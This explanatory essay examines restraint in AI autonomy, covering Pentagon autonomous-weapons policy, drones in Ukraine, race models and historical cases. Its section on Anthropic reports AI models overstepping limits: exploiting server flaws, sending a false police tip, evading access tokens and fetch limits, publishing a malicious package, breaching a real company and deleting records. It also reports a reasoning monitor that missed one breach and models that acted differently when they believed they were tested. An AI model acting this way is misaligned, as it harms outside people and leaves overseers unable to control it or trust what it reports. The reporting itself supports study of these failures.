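The military does seem to use some weapons with less autonomy than they are capable of. Anduril, an American defense company, makes Altius drones that can carry out an entire mission on their own, and advertises them as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that once a drone identifies a possible target, the operator still decides whether to attack. If troops use the drones this way in the field, it is a real abstention, because the drones already have the ability and somebody has chosen not to use it. The reasons are less clear, though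 Just Security attributes such limits partly to remaining weaknesses, including hacking and attacks on unintended targets. Like Anthropic's refusal, a limit based on these weaknesses would lose much of its justification if the technology became reliable.

Even the requirement that an operator select the target is open to interpretation. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is hard to tell whether the brigade or the drones selected those targets. A broad enough reading of "group" would let the military treat an autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous and skip the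 review.

### The revision, the defense bill and a new command

Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update the directive. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have finished one without releasing it, so the 2023 text remains the latest available. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), Hegseth's order on "any lawful use", issued five months before the memorandum, implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

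Congress began writing its own rules that same month. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. Committee staff wrote in their summary that a section of the draft would put the Pentagon's existing review process into law, with standards for human judgment and testing.

The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it somewhat more specific. As Liang describes the text, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the military must keep records of how the weapon chose its targets. A central archive would collect failures and near misses. A drone that picks a target while out of radio contact would fail these requirements if they apply throughout an attack, but it might pass if the weapon only has to be capable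 of supervision while connected. Overall, Liang judges that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a prohibition on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban is therefore less strict than the headline suggests, and it depends on the same undefined phrase as the directive. The committee's draft prohibits outright the use of AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which would turn a policy statement into law. It does not include the ban on AI that helps choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on June 2.

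Testing is another weak point, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to establish that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts, and the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Other provisions push for more autonomy outside weapons, including one that directs the department to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed". The draft also calls for a study of whether relying on AI erodes the skills of military personnel. Officers who no longer practice choosing targets would find it harder to notice when a machine chooses badly.

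The House Armed Services Committee's shorter version, approved on June 5, would require the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind. The department would decide the details, including how much human judgment to require.

Neither version appears to have become law by early December, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* includes no final text. A Senate motion to take up its bill failed on July 14, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The dispute holding up the legislation has almost nothing to do with its rules on autonomous weapons. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats in both chambers opposed the legislation because of the war in Iran.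 House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill before sending it to the Senate.

The Pentagon has started building an organization to use autonomous weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command (Oliverio 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). It would bring the services' separate drone programs under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo calls for nominating a commander by January 7 and reaching initial operations by October 1, 2027.

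A new unified command needs authorization from Congress. The Senate committee's summary describes its draft as "permitting" such a command, while Liang describes the draft as requiring one. According to the memo, if legislation does not arrive, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The planners evidently did not intend to wait for Congress to finish the bill, which also contains the limits.

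The command's name can mislead because the military often groups remotely piloted drones with autonomous ones. Its mission, according to the memo, is to produce and use large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The command could still have a person approve every strike, but that is harder with large numbers of drones, and the command's success will depend on fielding them quickly.

### The speed argument

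The pressure against human approval is strongest when there is no time to give it or no connection to give it over. For example, an enemy can cut the link between a drone and its operator by jamming, which floods the radio frequencies with noise. A drone that needs permission to attack then becomes useless, while one that can choose its own target can still attack.

An officer commanding a swarm of drones can have too little time to consider each decision. If twenty drones all find targets within the same minute, the officer has three seconds for each one. Adding officers solves this, but the military then loses the savings that made swarms attractive. Anduril markets teams of inexpensive drones "under the command of a single human operator".

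Missile defense leaves the least time to act. A missile that flies at 700 meters per second and appears 25 kilometers from a ship will arrive in about 36 seconds. In that time the crew has to detect it, identify it and shoot it down, possibly with a second attempt if the first misses, and several missiles may arrive together. For decades, navies have used defensive guns that can fire automatically. The directive exempts such systems, which shows that the Pentagon accepted this argument long before language models existed.

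These cases justify different amounts of autonomy. When the gun is used against incoming missiles, its targets can usually be identified by their speed and direction, and a person can supervise it and switch it off. Jamming is a good reason to let a drone steer itself after losing contact, but not necessarily to let it choose what to attack. The Switchblade 600, an American drone that crashes into its target, can keep pursuing a target its operator has already selected if the connection fails. An officer can also approve a group of targets before launching a swarm. But if a drone reaches a jammed area before anyone has identified a target there, requiring a person to select the target means giving up the attack.

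Refusing to let AI carry out attacks can put an army at a disadvantage that keeping AI out of nuclear launch does not. If one army's drones can still find targets under jamming and the other's can't, the first will destroy more equipment and lose fewer soldiers. Submarines and airborne commanders let a nuclear state retaliate without automating launch, but they can't make up for the second army's disadvantage.

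### Autonomous targeting in the Ukraine war

Both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine have used drones that complete part of an attack by themselves. In June 2025 Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb struck airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. Human operators selected the final target groups. According to Just Security, the drones could adjust their course after losing the pilot's signal, use onboard cameras to identify and prioritize targets, and detonate on impact. The Pentagon's definitions would probably class them as semi-autonomous because people chose the target groups, though the drones helped choose targets within those groups.

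Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that can search an area before diving onto a target), seems to go further. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly detect, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming prevents radio control. This description comes from Russia's enemy, and it is better evidence of what Ukrainian analysts think the drone can do than of how often it has selected its own targets.

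In 2021 a UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says a person is supposed to carry out precision strikes. Investigators can rarely tell from wreckage whether a person selected the target, so an agreement requiring a human to select targets would be hard to enforce.

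Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it considered human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", but it wanted each state to be free to choose among several ways of exercising that control. As long as "human control" remains undefined, a government can support it in principle and still field a weapon like the V2U.

Most people who want to keep human control accept that some weapons must react faster than a person can. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that governments prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limit where, for how long and against what kinds of objects other autonomous weapons may operate. These rules would still allow missile defense but would prohibit a drone that hunts for soldiers. People would also make their judgments earlier, while they still have time and before they lose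 contact with the weapon.

Another reply, which Just Security makes about the scattered tanks, is that if the swarm broke the laws of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack was responsible for the later one. Acting faster doesn't resolve this, and it leaves everyone less time to stop a mistake.

Kimball calls for a binding rule requiring human oversight at all times. He considers national policies inadequate because governments can change them, as the Pentagon is now doing with its directive. An army that stops its own drones from choosing targets is at a disadvantage if its enemy does not, and a treaty could reduce that disadvantage by restricting both. In 2023 the United Nations set a goal of concluding a treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Governments had still not agreed on a definition of such weapons when Trump ordered the directive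 rewritten in June 2026.

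## AI developers that limit what their own models may do

Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, also restricts its own use of its models. On October 9, 2026, it announced that it had turned off live internet access for all its internal tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. On November 30, it announced that it would delay training its next model, pause general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones), and wait two weeks before letting a new model help with research into better models.

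Anthropic took months to find out what some of its models had done with their internet access, even though it knows them better than any customer does.

### The actions that led Anthropic to disconnect its tests

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions behind the October decision into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
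- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used URL shorteners, services that replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact minimal. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

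Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, on a Ukrainian technology site, that these agents had tasks that involved finding things online, not hacking exercises. Anthropic conceded that its alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

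The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September were much more serious, and they did begin as hacking exercises. In each one, the testers told Claude that it had no internet access and instructed it to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic described four such incidents in its September assessment.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
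|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security vendor's database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
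| An internal research model | Broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise | Concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then stopped when it realized otherwise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic thought it had taken that reasoning too much at face value. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may also have stopped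 by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic faulted the model for biased reasoning, in which it interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It also thought such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases make that somewhat less reassuring because, although they did far less damage, Claude was running ordinary searches when it got around the tokens and fees.

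### A ban on internet access that failed

Anthropic had meant to withhold internet access in the four exercises, all built by an outside partner, but did not notice that they were connected to the internet. It first scanned about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident, from January, turned up there in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

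An employer whose staff have quietly installed OpenClaw has much the same problem. It cannot withhold access that it doesn't know an agent has.

The October suspension goes further, because it also covers tests in which Anthropic had wanted the model to be online. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also used to enable internet access deliberately in its cybersecurity tests. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's tests.

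Anthropic had first tried to make live access safer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, describes a classifier, a program that watches the model during a test. If the model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

When later tested on the summer's incidents, the new live monitors reliably detected the behavior. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

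Disconnecting the test avoids that failure, because no second AI has to judge what the first one is doing. Willison liked OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for the same reason. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic suspended its models' access after they misused it, rather than withholding it from the start, and plans to restore it. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) says the company must first be able to guarantee control of the agents, while Сизов says it is waiting until it is confident that it can monitor and control them. Confidence is an easier condition to meet than a guarantee, and Anthropic decides when it has met it. By early December, there was no public sign that the company had restored access.

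### What a test without the internet can miss

Anthropic now tests Claude offline, although many customers still use it online. It does not appear to have published an estimate of how much less realistic this makes its tests, but its own findings suggest which aspects of realism are lost.

A search agent can practice on stored copies of web pages, but the copies lack any later changes, and submitting a form on one has no effect. Testers can build a dummy police site to see whether Claude sends a false tip, but only if someone has thought of that failure first. Anthropic had not thought of the failure behind the summer's break-ins, and it had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

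A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30 percent of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world, where the same model might hold back or might excuse the action by claiming that the environment is simulated.

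Disconnecting every test from the internet could make this problem worse. The research model reasoned its way to the false conclusion that it was on a replica of the internet. A model with information that its developer tested only on replicas would have more reason to make the same mistake, and another misconfiguration could then connect it to the real internet while it was still acting on that conclusion.

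This is a reason to restore live access eventually, with closer monitoring, but not a strong reason to have kept it on in October, when the risk fell on website owners who had never agreed to take part in a test.

### Three measures in November

Amodei announced the other limits in an essay on November 30. They differ in what they hold back.

| Measure | What it holds back | Does it limit a model that already exists? | When it ends |
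|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | The start of pretraining for the next model | No | January, after at least six weeks |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Yes | When Anthropic's misuse filters improve |
| 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | Yes | After 14 days, for each model |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Delaying it postpones a more powerful model but doesn't reduce what Anthropic's current models are allowed to do. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay also doesn't change the availability of those models. Anthropic used the time partly to move more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment.

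The release pause limits who can use a finished model. It applies both to models that only answer questions and to models that act, because its purpose is to prevent misuse of either. As worded, it would still let Anthropic use the model internally or offer it to selected customers.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the 14-day wait applies before Anthropic uses a new model to improve future ones. A model doing that work can write and run the code that produces its successor, so this wait comes closest to withholding the ability to act. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment.

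A two-week wait would matter more if research sped up. If it takes six months to get from one model to the next, the wait adds about 8 percent to that cycle. If AI shortened the cycle to four weeks, the same wait would add 50 percent. Both figures are upper limits, because research can continue with older models during the wait. A fixed wait therefore does most to slow the process Amodei is most worried about, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

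### How much a six-week delay slows the field

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) attributed the six-week delay to a decision that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company then had. He specifically mentioned securing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He denied that any incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

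The rest of the world may gain much less time than Anthropic loses. Suppose Anthropic would have built a dangerous capability ten days before its nearest rival. If Anthropic loses six weeks and the rival loses none, the rival builds it first, and the world gains ten days. If the rival was already ahead, the world gains nothing. Anthropic's own loss may also be less than six weeks, because its smaller-scale research continues during the delay and it can make up some of the lost time later.

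A six-week delay can therefore erase a good part of Anthropic's lead and still barely change when somebody builds a dangerous system. The size of the effect depends on how close the rivals are and how much pretraining contributes to progress, and nobody outside the companies can know either well.

The value of the delay depends on more than its length. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its model weights from theft, or to train a model less prone to the reckless behavior of Mythos 5, the delay is useful even if it doesn't slow anyone else. But it is much harder for outsiders to check that alignment has improved than to check that six weeks have passed.

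### Anthropic's reasons for acting alone

In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. He expected progress to "still seem fast" even after a slowdown. His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

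Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators. A White House accord on superintelligence later called for similar steps across the industry.

The November essay also outlines legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and outside evaluators, and would limit speed. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps toward following those rules voluntarily. He still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and people would lose its benefits.

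Amodei thinks one company's restraint can spread through what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. By this account, restraint also helps Anthropic attract staff.

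Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the AI companies closely, likes this mechanism but cautions that job candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture, so they may cite a safety practice because they expect the company to like the answer. His larger objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which encourages others to race too. He considers the leaders' safety standard "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think leading on safety justifies racing. Amodei concedes that the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

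Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Most of the disagreement about the six-week delay to improve security and alignment is about whether this is true. The delay might be worthwhile if it is, but is far too short if it isn't.

### The charge of self-interest

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected in September that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was calling for a slower AI race while winning it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was ahead of OpenAI. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse and was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he did not want the AI industry to police itself.

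A slowdown that binds everyone benefits the leading company because its rivals have less chance to catch up. This explains a call for common limits better than it explains the November delay, which at first slows only Anthropic. A reputation for caution could still help Anthropic attract recruits, customers and future shareholders. Outsiders also can't tell whether the training run would have been ready to start in November anyway.

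RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was taking several costly actions besides the delay, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The transfer is harder to dismiss as publicity, because those researchers could have been improving the next product.

The motive matters less if other people can enforce the limit. Amodei's outline for legislation partly meets Karpf's demand that somebody other than the industry set the pace. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points. Until there is such a law, Anthropic can lengthen, shorten or drop its three measures as it likes.

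### The weakened promise to stop

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling serious risks from its models, Anthropic promised to halt progress on new models if they outpaced its safety measures. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company weakened this promise in the policy's third version, released in February 2026, the same month as the Pentagon's ultimatum.

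Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the policy change the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. He conceded that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, and he preferred ending it honestly to "pretending the experiment is working". But in his view the company now had "no commitments, only statements of intent", and outsiders could only decide whether to trust its leaders. He thought the old commitments had been valuable, even though they were not strictly binding, because Anthropic had treated breaking them as a serious matter.

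Nine months later Anthropic did something close to what the old promise had called for when it judged that its safety measures were not good enough for the next model and waited. The company evidently did not need the old wording to hold back. The wording would have mattered more if its leaders had wanted to go ahead, because critics could then have accused them of breaking a promise. Because the delay is voluntary, the company can go ahead in January without breaking a promise, even if the alignment is no better.

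In the November essay, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is loose because, as with the refusal to supply autonomous weapons, he names no test for deciding the question, and the people who would have to change their minds run the company.

### What other developers have done

OpenAI held back some of its work before Anthropic disclosed that it had done the same. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic was the second leading AI company to reveal that it had temporarily paused advanced training over attacks by rogue agents. According to Сизов, OpenAI's agents had worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, in search of information.

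Anthropic paused some of its work with unreleased models over the summer. After the first three incidents, it stopped cybersecurity evaluations of these models by outside groups and briefly stopped its own tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks it also kept the models out of the riskier settings for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Most of that training had resumed by September 1.

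Both companies were making repairs after an accident, which was clearly in their interest. Neither pause reflected a general reluctance to let models act. For example, OpenAI lets OpenClaw agents work with all of its code, and Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code customers in August, weeks after it disclosed the first break-ins.

Karpf reported that two of Amodei's rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favorably to his September essay. Mowshowitz wrote in December that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Agreeing that everyone should slow down requires no sacrifice from a company until it has to delay a model of its own. It is unclear whether any developer has matched the November delay or the 14-day wait, or whether Google DeepMind, Meta and the leading Chinese companies restrict their own use of their models in comparable ways.

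## How competition acts on an organization that abstains

The figures in this example are invented. A company could save $4 million a year by letting an AI agent change customers' accounts. Each year the agent has a 2 percent chance of causing $300 million of harm, an expected loss of $6 million. If the company bears all of that loss, abstaining leaves it $2 million a year better off on average.

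Now suppose rivals use such agents, cut their prices and take business that had earned the company $3 million a year. If the company's own agent would win that business back, letting it act is worth $7 million a year. That is more than the expected loss of $6 million, so abstaining no longer pays, although the agent is no safer than before. The company would now accept up to a 2.3 percent yearly chance of the harm, compared with 1.3 percent without rivals.

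Suppose two identical companies each decide whether to let an agent act, and a company that acts takes $3 million a year in business from one that abstains. That business only moves from one company to the other. The table gives one company's average yearly result, in millions of dollars, compared with its result if both abstain.

| | The rival abstains | The rival's agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| The company abstains | 0 | −3 |
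| The company's agent acts | +1 | −2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains $1 million by letting its agent act. The same is true of the rival, so both act, and each ends up $2 million worse off than if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Either company could sincerely support a law against such agents while using one.

A company without rivals may also let the agent act. If half of the harm falls on outsiders who cannot recover their losses, the company expects to lose $3 million and save $4 million. It therefore uses the agent, even though the total expected harm exceeds the savings.

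Organizations can rarely quantify the business they would lose by abstaining. The loss may be large, as when other developers signed Pentagon contracts after Anthropic refused to supply fully autonomous weapons. Some abstainers may even gain business from customers who dislike AI.

### A model of a race to build AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competition would push developers to neglect safety. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, but thought the model could also apply to other technologies where being first is a large advantage. It has five quantities:

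- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If it is low, a team gains a lot by skipping precautions.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

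Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely. A team can therefore lose to one that is both less capable and less careful. For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4 and whose AI has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

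A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has raised the chance of disaster by *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this value is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

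The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Danger rises with enmity between the teams and, in most situations, with the number of teams. It falls as capability becomes more important, and when capability hardly matters, the teams take no precautions.

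The race is safest when the teams know least about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can choose. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

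In this model, a team that insists on complete safety subtracts a full point from its score, so it loses unless it is far more capable than the others. If it loses, the winner's lower safety level determines what happens to everyone, which means one team's restraint protects people only if that team wins.

Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, especially for organizations that use agents rather than build them. In the model, the race ends when one team wins, and after that only the winner's safety matters. Hospitals and software companies compete year after year, and an agent at the least successful of them can still do harm. The model also assumes that each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount, whereas some precautions, such as keeping logs, may slow a company only a little and help it fix its product. All teams are equally hostile to one another, and there are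 no customers, courts or governments.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of these simplifications and suggest refining the model with less precise information, enmity that varies between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. The percentages are useless as forecasts, but the finding that a team with a small lead over hostile rivals has little room for caution is more durable. Even that may be too optimistic, because a disaster in the model wipes out everything the winner gained, whereas real companies can often leave part of the damage to others.

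### The rising cost of abstaining

Few organizations would lose business by refusing agents if agents could do very little. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks how much they can do by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

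The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

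Models are also weaker when nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may partly have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports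 that the agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and few employers have staff as skilled at using AI as these respondents. But if their estimate is even roughly right, a rival laboratory that refused agents would need a much larger staff to keep up.

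The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A limit such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research therefore slows research more than it would have in February.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasters have greatly overestimated what agents do in real work. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's internal results for the same models. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations predicted that agents could handle tasks 33 times as long as those they did handle. This is a good reason to doubt that most employers already lose as much by abstaining as the time horizons suggest. It is a weaker reason to expect the loss to stay small,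 since OpenAI's success rates on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months.

None of these figures measures the chance of serious harm. In the invented example, a better agent might save $8 million instead of $4 million, and then abstaining would not pay even without rivals. The same agent might also make fewer mistakes. If the yearly chance of the $300 million harm fell to 1 percent, continuing to abstain would be a waste. But a company may respond to a better agent by giving it access to more accounts, which would increase the damage from a single error.

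### Technologies that people held back for decades

Competition does not always end restraint. The research group AI Impacts collects cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations, which its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines as cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. In the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa summarizes three case studies by a colleague, Jeffrey Heninger.

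Nuclear power is one example. Italy banned it, and safety regulation in the United States made plants ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts. Such restrictions sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. They have lasted for decades partly because they reinforced themselves. Builders usually learn to make a new technology more cheaply, but with few new plants they had little chance to do so, so nuclear power stayed expensive in many places and fewer people wanted it. The restraint was also local. Neighboring France went on using nuclear power, and Italy did not reverse its policy to match.

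Another is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Korzekwa writes that such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. The first covid vaccine challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several conventionally tested vaccines. Ethics boards must approve medical experiments, and their members can expect blame if a trial goes badly but little credit if it goes well. A drug company that ran a trial without their approval would have lost its standing in medicine.

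Parties outside the competition enforced the limits on nuclear power and challenge trials. A vaccine maker that ran no challenge trial had little reason to fear that a rival would run one, because the rival faced the same ethical rules. A company that gives up agents while its competitors use them is in a quite different position. The cases also show that restraint can last without being wise. Korzekwa considers public support for the current nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken".

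A norm without formal enforcement can weaken quickly. Heninger also studied geoengineering, such as spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Climate scientists mostly avoided research on it for years, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold, though nobody has yet used the technique on a large scale.

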